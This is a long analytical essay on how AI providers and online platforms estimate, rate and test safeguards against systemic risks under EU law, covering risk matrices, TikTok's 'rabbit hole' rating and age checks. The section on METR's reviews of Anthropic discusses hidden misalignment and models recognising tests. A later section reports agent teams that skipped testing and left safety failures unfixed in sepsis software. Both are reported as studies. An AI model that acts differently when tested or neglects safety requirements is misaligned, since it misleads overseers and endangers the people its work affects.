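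That reply works for uncertainty about the numbers but not for model uncertainty. In SaferAI's method, any route to harm that the analysts left out counts as zero risk, so the range is too narrow even if they report their uncertainty about the numbers honestly. They chose nine scenarios from a much larger set of possible combinations and admit a bias towards familiar kinds of attack. They also say that their ranges describe uncertainty about the average outcome and probably understate the total risk where rare, extreme losses dominate.

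Critics can also point to the lack of a track record. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) acknowledges that some AI risks, such as loss of control, have no precedent, but notes that the US nuclear regulator uses expert judgement successfully. The comparison is limited because nuclear engineers have long records of how often pumps and valves fail. An AI assessor can learn very little from a few years without a catastrophe. Three years without a catastrophic attack would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a yearly probability of one as high as 63%, even if AI models had not changed in that time.

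As a compromise, Wisakanto and colleagues' adaptation of probabilistic risk assessment has assessors choose between likelihood bands that span orders of magnitude, so they don't have to justify an estimate of 2% rather than 3%. Even a tenfold band would be too narrow for the hospital case, because the top of the range is 81 times the bottom when the errors are independent.

Numerical risk estimates are currently more useful for comparing the steps of an attack, or for finding where experts disagree, than for deciding whether to release a model. For common harms, a provider could build a track record fairly quickly. It could publish 90% confidence ranges for quantities such as next year's ransomware losses, then count how many of the true values fell inside them. If only half did, readers would know to widen the provider's other ranges too. However, accurate ransomware forecasts would not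 prove that the same experts can judge the risk of a biological attack.

### Manipulation and slow damage to institutions

The four factors suit a single attack because it has a perpetrator, a start and a clear outcome. They also suit some kinds of manipulation. For example, a criminal who uses a chatbot to run romance scams makes a certain number of attempts, succeeds with some victims and takes a sum of money from each.

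An attempt is harder to define when a popular chatbot leans slightly towards one side of a political question, because there may be no attacker and people disagree about where information or persuasion ends and manipulation begins. Damage per success is also not a stable quantity that an expert could estimate, because it depends on how close the election is. If the chatbot shifts the votes of one in a thousand of its 50 million users, that is 50,000 votes, which would not change the result of most elections but could decide a close one.

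Multiplying risk factors works even less well for slow damage to institutions. Suppose AI search answers draw readers away from local newspapers, and the papers lay off reporters. With fewer reporters there is less local news to read, so more readers leave. Losing 3% of reporters a year adds up to 26% over ten years, and losing 6% a year adds up to 46%, yet nothing in any single year looks like an incident. Each year's loss depends on the last, so an analyst can't estimate the factors separately and multiply them.

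Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover harmful manipulation, but have tested it mainly on cyberattacks. They do not claim that it applies to diffuse risks that build up through a chain of effects, such as disruption of the labour market. For such risks, an assessor would do better to choose a few indicators, such as the number of local reporters or people's trust in election results, and record them before the model becomes widespread. Feedback diagrams can show which indicators to watch. Comparing places where people use AI heavily with similar places where they use it less would then give some idea of the model's contribution.

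This difference could distort a provider's priorities. A provider that can estimate the harm from ransomware in euros, but can only describe the harm from the decline of local news in words, will tend to focus on ransomware even if it does less harm.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a provider can argue for an estimate almost entirely in words. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment* (a model having aims or tendencies its makers did not intend) as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report.

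The argument is a chain of claims, one of which is that severe misalignment undetected by Anthropic and affecting the model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim, including experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones. Anthropic says that each line of evidence makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion has to come from combining them.

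How well the tests combine depends on how independent they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experience with earlier models puts the probability of hidden misalignment at 20%, and that a safe model is three times as likely as a misaligned one to pass each of two tests. Passing one test lowers the probability to about 8%, and passing both lowers it to about 3% if the tests are independent. If a model that can fool one test can always fool the other, the second pass adds no information and the probability stays at about 8%.

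If a model recognises that it is being tested, several tests could give misleading results at once. METR (2026) raised this as its main disagreement in a March review of an earlier Anthropic report, and Anthropic's August report lists it as a limitation.

In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

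The reasons for agreeing on a risk rating matter as much as the agreement itself. A rating that depends on safeguards can hold for the next model if the safeguards still work, but one that depends on limited capabilities gets weaker with every more capable model. If the company's methods might miss a higher risk, nobody can be sure of noticing when that second kind of rating stops being true. The Code addresses this by requiring signatories to state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold.

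Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the company's reasoning without testing its models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

METR had much more access when it examined whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Such a speedup could make models more dangerous faster than anyone can assess them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

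Readers can check little of the evidence behind that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. A second group of experts with the same access might therefore have reached a different conclusion.

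### The AI Office's first requests

Regulators can request information from a company without waiting for it to invite reviewers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Providers whose models pose systemic risk were also asked about their duties under Article 55. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, infers that the Office expects them to have their documentation ready.

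Signing the Code does not exempt a company from such questions. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Code lets each signatory choose the form of its estimates, so the Office may need to ask them all the same questions before it can compare their answers. It could ask each provider what probability range it means by a word like "unlikely", and what test result would change its assessment.

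The Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on the models. These channels could bring in evidence that a provider's own monitoring missed, particularly about harms that appear only after another company builds the model into a product.

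## Rating risks and combining the ratings

After estimating its risks, a company has to decide which ones to deal with first. Large platforms usually do this with a *risk matrix*, a grid with severity on one axis and probability on the other. Each cell has a label such as "low" or "medium", and a risk takes the label of the cell it falls in.

Companies often rate each risk twice, first as inherent risk, before safeguards, and then as residual risk, which is the inherent rating lowered according to how well they think their safeguards work. In the first round of DSA reports, Meta rated both for 122 individual risks and Google for up to 40, while TikTok rated only residual risk, according to Bernard. Google called the inherent rating "theoretical, imprecise, and abstract" because it has had safeguards for years.

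The residual rating can be just as weakly supported. Google gave itself credit for having safeguards, for how much they covered, and for taking part in industry initiatives, none of which proves that harm fell. Its auditor, EY, found that Google complied with the law but told it to document its scoring well enough for an auditor to repeat the process.

Labels also don't show how much a safeguard reduces a risk. Suppose that, on an invented scale from 0 to 100, "medium" covers 20 to 40 and "medium-high" covers 40 to 60. A safeguard that cuts a risk from 41 to 39 lowers its label to "medium", while one that cuts a risk from 59 to 41 leaves the label at "medium-high", even though the second reduction is nine times as large.

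### How a grid can reverse the order

The simplest grid measures probability and severity from 0 to 1 and divides both scales at 0.5:

| | Severity below 0.5 | Severity 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability 0.5 or more** | Medium | High |
| **Probability below 0.5** | Low | Medium |

A risk with a probability of 0.49 and a severity of 0.49 is rated "low", while one with a probability of 0.51 and a severity of 0.01 is rated "medium". Multiplying probability by severity gives an expected harm of 0.2401 for the first and 0.0051 for the second, so the "low" risk is about 47 times as large. A company that addressed risks in order of their labels would start with the smaller risk.

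Adding rows and columns to a risk matrix makes each cell cover a narrower range, but many companies then multiply the row number by the column number, as if level 4 were twice level 2. Suppose that level 2 severity means 100 people harmed and level 4 means 10,000, while level 2 probability means 10% and level 4 means 60%. A likely, mild risk (probability 4, severity 2) and an unlikely, severe one (probability 2, severity 4) both score 8, but the expected harm is 60 people for the first and 1,000 for the second.

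The best-known critique of these grids, published by the risk analyst Anthony Cox in 2008, showed that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, sometimes less than 10%. If the more probable risks tend to be less severe, a grid can even do worse than a coin toss. For example, if probability and severity always add up to 0.75, the risks labelled "low" in the grid above have expected harms between 0.125 and 0.141, while those labelled "medium" have expected harms of 0.125 or less, so the grid gets every comparison between the two labels wrong.

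No real list of risks is that neat, so most grids will do better than this. But the blog Eight to Late (2009), which explains Cox's argument, notes that negative correlations between frequency and severity are quite common. Platforms are a clear example, since insults are frequent and mostly minor, while live-streamed killings are rare and terrible.

Defenders of the risk matrix reply that its purpose is to start a discussion. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), though critical of the method, acknowledges that it is simple, that people grasp its traffic-light colours at once, and that it works with little or no data. If a lawyer and a child-safety specialist put the same risk in different cells, they will have to explain why, and their explanations may be more useful than the rating.

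That defence works for a grid used in a workshop, but not for a published report that contains the label without the discussion. *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, reviewed reports from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. It found that platforms generally list their criteria for severity but do not explain what level of risk they accept or what measurements led to each rating. X, for example, sorts its risks into three tiers without disclosing the thresholds between them.

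### TikTok's "rabbit hole" rating

One label can also cover several different paths to harm. In its 2025 assessment, TikTok acknowledged that its recommender system may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing of what it calls "Concentrated Content" may harm their well-being even if every video follows its rules. It placed this risk in a category called "Online Engagement Risks", along with extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, reports the ratings for the whole category, which covers both minors and adults:

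- severity: Medium-High
- probability: Likely
- inherent risk: Medium-High
- residual risk: Medium

These paths have little in common. A dangerous challenge can kill a child in minutes, whereas extended use may cause millions of people to lose some sleep. The effects of repeated exposure may be mild for most users and severe for a few, because in the recommender loop described earlier, a small difference in how someone responds can determine whether exposure levels off. If one of these risks doubled while another halved, the category's rating could still be "Medium".

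The evidence for the residual rating has a more basic flaw. TikTok's main safeguard against rabbit holes is "dispersion", which is meant to stop the feed from recommending a series of similar videos, but TikTok does not disclose how much repetition it tolerates. To support the Medium rating, it cites its removals of videos that break its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion applies to videos that TikTok does not remove because they break no rule. As Isola points out, the removals do not show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme.

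ECNL found this mistake on ten pages of the report, where TikTok cited its rate of proactive removals as "a positive indicator of the efficacy" of its moderation.

TikTok may have had better evidence. At one time, it had a control group of about 10% of its users who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure, according to an internal review reported by Bloomberg and described in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026). Comparing what the two groups watched would have tested the changes directly.

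On 6 November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the DSA in how it both assessed and reduced this risk. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes the concern as "endless and repeated exposure" to content about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. Officials told journalists that TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own assessments but had not analysed them properly.

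Martin reports that the investigators obtained internal documents and analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including trends such as "what I eat in a day". They concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while.

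The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for and to stop using viewing time to choose videos, according to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026). It also wants TikTok to make user controls easier to find and to test its algorithm regularly. TikTok can respond before the Commission makes its final decision, which could include a fine.

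TikTok rejected the findings, calling the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and saying they distort its platform's architecture and commitment to safety, according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). It also said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. The quoted statement identifies no specific error.

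Anyone can see from TikTok's own report that the rating doesn't match its evidence, which would be a weakness even if the feed turned out to be harmless. The claim that dispersion doesn't work is harder for outsiders to judge, because it depends on tests whose methods the Commission keeps secret to stop platforms from gaming them. TikTok has the right to examine and challenge that evidence, but the public cannot yet evaluate it.

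The European Commission has meanwhile considered separately the risks that TikTok combined. Its preliminary findings of February 2026, announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), dealt with infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, which relate mainly to extended use.

### Adding up unlike harms

TikTok also gave all fundamental rights together a single residual rating of Medium, and ECNL objects that nobody can tell which rights are most affected. A combined rating depends on how the scores are combined. If five rights are each scored from 1 for little harm to 5 for severe harm, scores of 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1 average 1.8, while five scores of 2 average 2. The average makes the second case look worse, although only the first includes a severe violation. Using the highest score would rank the first case as worse, but it would give one severe violation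 the same rating as five.

Harms of different kinds raise a harder problem, because they have no common unit. In another invented example, a platform can run a filter for self-harm videos at a strict or a lenient setting:

| Each month | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Children who see self-harm videos | 100 | 300 |
| Lawful posts wrongly hidden | 50,000 | 10,000 |

The strict setting protects 200 more children and hides 40,000 more lawful posts, so it is better only if protecting one child is worth hiding more than 200 lawful posts. Some of the hidden posts may come from people describing their recovery, which makes this harder to judge. Election harms are even harder to judge, because they depend on how close the result is as well as on how many people are misled.

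The companies currently set these weights, usually without writing them down. Outsiders have some input, but governments and law enforcement dominated X's consultations, according to ECNL. Liberties and EPD, two European civil society groups, found that platforms often mention consulting stakeholders without showing that this changed how they score severity.

A regulator could prescribe the weights, which would make reports comparable. But the regulator would then be deciding how many lawful posts one child's safety is worth, which looks very much like the kind of political choice that, in Palumbo's view, the EU legislature may not delegate. A more modest rule would require companies to leave out totals and publish the break-even point wherever a safeguard reduces one harm but increases another. Readers who are told that the figure is 200, rather than just "Medium", can apply their own values.

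### Rare disasters and common small harms

Even harms of the same kind can be hard to combine. A feature that injures 1,000 people every year has the same expected harm as one with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of injuring a million, but there are reasons to worry more about the second. A company can learn from the first feature's early injuries and change it, while hospitals could not treat a million people at once. The second feature's expected harm is also harder to estimate. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the expected harm is ten times as high, and ten years without an incident would provide little evidence about which probability is right.

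But giving disasters extra weight can justify almost any restriction, because someone can always imagine a worse disaster. It also takes attention away from people who are being hurt now. Reporting the expected harm and the worst plausible case separately would at least let readers see which one a decision is based on.

Separate labels for rare risks also don't show how likely it is that at least one will happen, or whether they would happen together. A company might reasonably label each of 20 disasters "unlikely" if each has a 2% chance of happening in a given year. If the disasters are independent, the chance that at least one happens that year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If they all have the same cause, the chance could be as low as 2%, but then all 20 would happen together.

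### Ranges, evidence grades and separate paths

A company could keep the grid for its first workshop and publish something more informative. Part of an entry for a video platform might look like this, again with invented figures:

| Path, for users under 18 | Harm per year after safeguards | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated body-image videos | 2,000–40,000 new eating disorders | Weak: test accounts and expert judgement |
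| Late-night use | 300,000–500,000 with regular sleep loss | Moderate: usage records and a survey |
| Dangerous challenges | 20–50 serious injuries | Strong: hospital reports |

The *ranges* remove the sharp cut-offs that caused the reversal at 0.49 and 0.51. Where two ranges overlap, readers can see that the order is uncertain. But a range takes more work than a label, and a company with no data may invent one. Ranges also don't make an eating disorder comparable with lost sleep.

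The *evidence grade* prevents a confident guess from being mistaken for a measurement. It would have helped with X's claim that one of its warning labels for posts was about 99% accurate. ECNL reports that this figure comes from appeals: users appealed about 2% of the labels, and X reversed 1% of those it reviewed. The figure therefore leaves out the roughly 98% of labels that nobody appealed and every post that should have had a label but didn't.

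Grades would also give regulators a reason to check the evidence behind a reassuring rating. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* found significant gaps between how Meta and TikTok describe their safeguards in EU reports and how well those safeguards work according to internal documents in US lawsuits. A company might treat "weak evidence" as a reason to do nothing, so a weak grade on a serious risk should oblige it to run a test.

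Rating each path separately would have improved TikTok's report the most, and it requires no new data. But a company can abuse this method by dividing a large risk into thirty small ones and rating each of them low, so it still has to estimate the combined harm wherever the harms are measured in units that can be added.

### Risk tiers and acceptance criteria

None of these changes determines how much risk is too much. The Code of Practice for AI models has companies decide this in advance by defining risk tiers and acceptance criteria. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates this for an imaginary developer. Its tier for cyberattacks begins when a model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must be able to prevent most malicious attackers from stealing it.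 Before releasing it, the company must verify the identity of anyone who wants to use the model's advanced hacking abilities.

A *safety margin* allows for mistakes in the testing. Suppose a model solves half of the five-hour challenges, but the testers think they may have missed up to half of its ability. With a twofold margin, the company treats the result as ten hours and applies the safeguards for the tier that ten hours falls in. The margin must also cover progress between tests, which is one reason the imaginary developer tests again each time the computation behind a model doubles.

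A tier has a cut-off, just as a grid does, and a model at 7.9 hours is hardly safer than one at 8.1. This is less of a problem here because the company uses the cut-off to trigger safeguards, not to rank risks, and the margin makes any error likely to be on the safe side. The company also commits itself before it knows the result, which makes it harder to adjust the rating to suit a launch date.

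The tier still measures only a capability, not harm, and the developer sets its own threshold. METR does not believe its example would reduce risks to acceptable levels. But the example requires the company to judge its overall risk as well as each risk separately, and the company would have to consider the problem of 20 unlikely disasters in that overall judgment.

Platforms could borrow the idea, although the DSA does not require them to set a limit in advance. A video platform might commit to showing no more than one in 1,000 users under 18 over 20 body-image videos in a day, and to changing its recommender if the measured share, plus a margin for error, exceeds one in 1,000. Experts would argue about both numbers. But TikTok's dispersion system must already apply some limit on repetition, and Isola notes that the company adjusts its "risk tolerance" internally. Publishing a limit would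 let experts argue about it in public.

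## Choosing safeguards and testing whether they work

Once a company has rated its risks, it has to choose safeguards. Article 35 of the DSA requires them to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective" and "tailored to the specific systemic risks" that the provider has identified (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). A safeguard is effective if it reduces harm, and proportionate if the reduction justifies what people lose in speech, privacy or convenience.

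Regulators have given little guidance on which safeguards they would accept. Under the DSA, the European Board for Digital Services is supposed to publish best practices every year, but its second report, from July 2026, only lists what companies do, and the Board warns readers not to interpret any of it as best or even good practice. The Board intends to identify best practices in later editions.

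### Counting activity and measuring harm

Companies often report activity, such as the number of posts removed or of parents who switched on a control, but such counts can reveal little about whether a safeguard works. In its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, found that 32 online services completed more than 69 million age checks in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. Yet the proportion of children who encountered harmful content online did not change. The checks may still have helped, because exposure might otherwise have risen, but a before-and-after comparison can't show whether it would have.

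People who turn on a screen-time limit probably already wanted to cut down, so comparing them with other users makes the tool look more effective than it is. The company can avoid this by offering the tool to randomly chosen users and comparing everyone who received the offer with everyone who didn't. If only 10% accept, and each of them cuts their use by 30 minutes a day, the average reduction among everyone offered the tool is three minutes a day.

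### Test designs

The most direct test leaves a random group of users without the safeguard. In an invented example, a platform tries a new filter and finds that 4.0% of users without it see harmful videos in a week, compared with 3.2% of users who have it. The 95% interval for the drop is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two percentages and n is the number of users in each group. With 10,000 users per group, the drop is between about 0.3 and 1.3 percentage points. On a platform with 50 million users, that means roughly 140,000 to 660,000 fewer people exposed each week.

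With 1,000 users per group, the interval runs from a rise of 0.8 points to a fall of 2.4. It includes zero, so the company can't rule out that the filter does nothing. The company also can't conclude that the filter fails, because a test this small would miss a real drop of 0.8 points about five times out of six. The company would need about 8,500 users per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop that size.

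A company that is unwilling to leave anyone unprotected for long can use *staged introduction*, which gives users the safeguard in random order, for example a fifth of them each month, until everyone has it. Those still waiting serve as the comparison group. Once the last fifth has the safeguard, no comparison group remains, so this design is poor at detecting effects that take a long time to appear or wear off.

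*Comparison across regions* suits safeguards that apply to a whole country, and those whose effects spill over from one user to another. Suppose exposure falls from 4.0% to 3.2% in a country that gets the filter, and from 4.1% to 3.8% in one that doesn't. If exposure in the first country would also have fallen by 0.3 points without the filter, then the filter accounts for the other 0.5 points. An election in one of the countries could easily break that assumption. Adding millions of users doesn't help much, because there is still only one pair of countries to compare.

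### Notes, feeds and prompts

Community Notes on X are short corrections that volunteers write and other volunteers rate. X shows a note under a post if enough raters with different political views find it helpful. University of Giessen's *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media* estimated from 237,180 fact-checked cascades (posts and their reposts) that notes reduced the later spread of misleading posts by 61.2% on average. But notes often appear after the fastest phase of sharing. If a post already has 80% of the reposts it would get without a note, cutting the rest by 61.2% reduces the total by only about 12%.

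The rating threshold also creates a natural experiment. Posts with notes scoring just above it should closely resemble posts with notes scoring just below it, except that the public sees only the first group's notes. A study of 264,600 posts from 2024 and early 2025 found that authors were 32% more likely to delete a post if its note was public, according to the University of Rochester. The Giessen analysis found a 94.3% increase in deletions. Both could be right, since the lower figure applies only to notes near the threshold, but an assessor shouldn't quote either as the general effect of notes. Both may also be out of date because, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, X began allowing AI accounts to write notes in late 2025.

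Changing what a feed promotes has had smaller measured effects. Stray and colleagues used alternative feeds to reduce the gap between users' feelings towards the two main US parties by 1.5 degrees. Among Americans, that gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades, so the reduction is equivalent to undoing two and a half years of growth.

The new feeds barely changed how long people used the platforms. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. This weakens the argument that a less divisive feed must drive users away, although the extension worked only on desktop computers. The polarisation result is fragile. Stray and colleagues registered ten main outcomes in advance and found significant effects on three. If none of ten unrelated outcomes had really changed, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one significant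 result.

Prompts can reduce use by much more. Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) reports an experiment with 269 teenagers who installed an app on their phones. After two weeks of normal use, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three prompts for four weeks:

- a six-second wait every time they opened social media, which cut daily use by 36%;
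- a request to say how long they planned to stay, with reminders if they went over, which cut it by 31%;
- a question about their reasons and feelings on every fifth opening, which made little difference.

These percentages compare each group with its own first two weeks, because every group received a prompt. The lack of an unprompted group matters less than it normally would, because the third group's use barely changed. If use had fallen because a holiday ended or the novelty of taking part wore off, it should have fallen in that group too. A bigger problem is that the app recorded only phone use, so time that moved to a laptop would look like a reduction.

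In February 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary view that TikTok's time-management tools don't seem effective, because they are easy to dismiss and create little friction. Euronews' *TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law, Commission says* (2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". TikTok argued that experts have no single approach to screen time, so it offers a range of tools. The Danish experiment supports the Commission's point about friction, since a delay that users can't skip can work where an occasional question doesn't.

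A safeguard can reduce use without reducing harm, though. The Danish teenagers reported no change in well-being. In a three-week trial with 70 iPhone users, *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* (2026) found that reminders cut use of each person's most problematic app by about 29 minutes a day but did not significantly reduce problematic social media use. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* describes an attempt to repeat an influential 2018 study in which students who limited their use became less lonely. The new studies, the first three of which had 644 participants under 30, did not find that limits improved well-being. A platform that adds a waiting screen to protect teenagers' sleep should therefore measure their sleep.

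### Pornhub and users who go elsewhere

A safeguard can work on one service and fail overall if users move to another. Pornhub made this argument in its 2026 risk assessment when it again refused to introduce site-wide age checks, saying they would push people towards less safe alternatives and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, according to Scott and Jahangir. Pornhub's owner, Aylo, told Reuters that checks by individual websites often fail and drive users to "unregulated sites with little or no safety infrastructure" (Foo, 2026, *Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX, XVideos charged with breaching EU tech rules, risk fines*).

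The best evidence on where users go comes from the United States, where 25 states have passed age-check laws since 2023. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 people to compare states before and after access changed. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top adult sites, 50 were on sites that ignored the laws. The other 50 hours were on sites that restricted access:

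- 30 continued through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location;
- 10 moved to sites that ignored the laws;
- 10 disappeared.

These figures allow a rough test of Pornhub's argument. Leaving aside any risk from the VPNs, ten hours moved to other sites and ten disappeared, so the restrictions would have increased total harm only if an hour on the other sites was more than twice as harmful as an hour on Pornhub. Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift to obscure sites outside the top 25. But their panel included only adults, and Pornhub blocked nearly everyone in these states instead of checking ages, so the results may not carry over to children who face an age check.

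Ofcom tracked the devices of 8- to 14-year-olds after the UK's rules took effect and found that 8% visited a pornography site in a month. Half of those children visited only sites with age checks, and many visits lasted a few seconds. But 47% of the sites the children visited had no checks. Five children were tracked both before and after the rules took effect and visited pornography sites in both periods. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, but one boy who had previously visited only Pornhub went on to visit 25 sites. Five children are far too few for an estimate, but Ofcom reached a similar conclusion overall, that checks work on individual sites though not yet across the sector.

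Pornhub is therefore right that some users move to other sites, but that is a better argument for covering its competitors than for exempting Pornhub. In the US study, XVideos and XNXX were the largest sites that ignored the laws. The European Commission has preliminarily found both in breach of the DSA, according to SCL's *European Commission preliminarily finds Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos in breach* (2026). Aylo also has a commercial reason to oppose checks, since Ofcom found that many sites lost visitors and revenue after introducing them. The privacy objection is harder to dismiss, because visit counts don't show what happens to people's identity documents.

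### Wrongful removals and fading effects

Lawful posts that a filter wrongly removes are harder to detect than displacement, which shows up in traffic data, because users may never learn that a post existed. A company can estimate the number of wrongful removals by running the filter silently in the group that doesn't have it. The filter records which posts it would have removed but leaves them up, and reviewers label a random sample of them. If 15% of the sample is lawful and within the rules, the company can estimate that about 15% of the filter's removals would be wrong. It shouldn't use this method for material such as child abuse images, which it has to remove whenever it finds them.

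Some safeguards also become less effective as people adapt. Scammers reword their advertisements, and users learn to tap past a warning. If a filter's effect shrank by a tenth each month, only 28% of it would remain after a year, but the filter could pass a four-week test before most of that decline occurred. The UK's age checks have weakened for a different reason. Sites without checks have gained visitors, so the number of sites with them among the country's 100 most popular pornography sites has fallen steadily since January 2026.

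Detecting this requires measuring for longer. An experiment described by The Hamilton Project (2026) followed 1,933 people for 15 weeks and continued for six weeks after a payment for using social media less had ended. A platform could also measure for longer by keeping a small random group without the safeguard and regularly replacing its members so that nobody goes unprotected for long.

### Safeguards in AI models and in society

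The developer of an AI model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or restrict who may use it. Other organisations can make society harder to damage, for instance by keeping offline copies of hospital records. These two approaches fail in different circumstances.

Suppose criminals attack hospitals 100 times a year, 40 of them with help from one company's model, and every attack does the same damage. A filter that blocks the model's help in 80% of those 40 attacks would prevent 32 attacks if the criminals had no alternative. If half of the blocked attackers switched to another model, it would prevent 16. If 60% of hospitals adopted offline backups that halve the damage of an attack, total damage would fall by 30%, whichever model the attackers used, if any. With half of the blocked attackers switching models, the filter and backups together would reduce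 total damage by 41%.

The company can install the filter in weeks and pay for it alone, whereas thousands of hospitals might take years to set up backups. The company also shouldn't lower its risk estimate based on backups that hospitals only plan to install.

There is little measured evidence on which AI safeguards reduce harm to society, so some researchers have asked experts. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, surveyed 76 specialists about 27 measures that AI companies could take against four kinds of risk. These are the shares who agreed that a measure would effectively reduce a risk, from the lowest to the highest of the four:

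| Measure | Experts who agreed |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audits before release | 62–87% |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

The percentages show how many experts think a measure works, not how much risk it removes. Uuk and colleagues asked the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out properly and that a capable regulator supervised them. These assumptions leave out much of what goes wrong in practice. Only a quarter of the people the researchers approached replied, and just 8% of those who did worked in industry. The three most popular measures are all ways of finding problems, so they reduce harm only if somebody acts on the findings.

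### An experiment with teams of AI agents

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested safeguards directly and asked why teams of AI agents sometimes build less safe products than a single agent running on the same model. In the main task, agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it couldn't do both. In the test group of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating just 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

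In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. The researchers typically ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two.

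The gap remained when agents reviewed one another's work, even in runs with explicit instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped partially with two models. The only arrangement that reliably closed the gap had the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and made one agent safety lead, with authority to fix any part of the software.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often and were less likely to fix the failures they found. Differences in testing, discovering and fixing problems statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of safeguards, because nobody randomised these behaviours and the AI model that identified them from transcripts had been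 given each run's outcome. The model was, however, instructed to quote evidence for every judgement.

The models ranked differently on a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation. Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap, at three points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. The combined safeguard was again the most reliable, but with one model it still left a gap of eight points. A developer therefore can't assume that a team found safe on one task will be safe on another. Models from other companies may also behave differently.

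The experiment also shows that expert approval, which the survey measured, is a poor substitute for testing a safeguard. Review by others failed when it was tested on agents, even though it sounds as sensible for them as outside audits do for companies. This result doesn't show that human auditors would fail too.

### Choosing when the estimates disagree

A company often has to act before anyone knows which account of a harm is right. Suppose nobody knows whether harassment on a platform follows the branching model, where one view can be enough, or the threshold model, where people wait for several friends to join in. Analysts estimate how three safeguards would change the amount of harassment in each case (the figures are invented):

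| Safeguard | Branching | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt before sharing | 40% less | No change |
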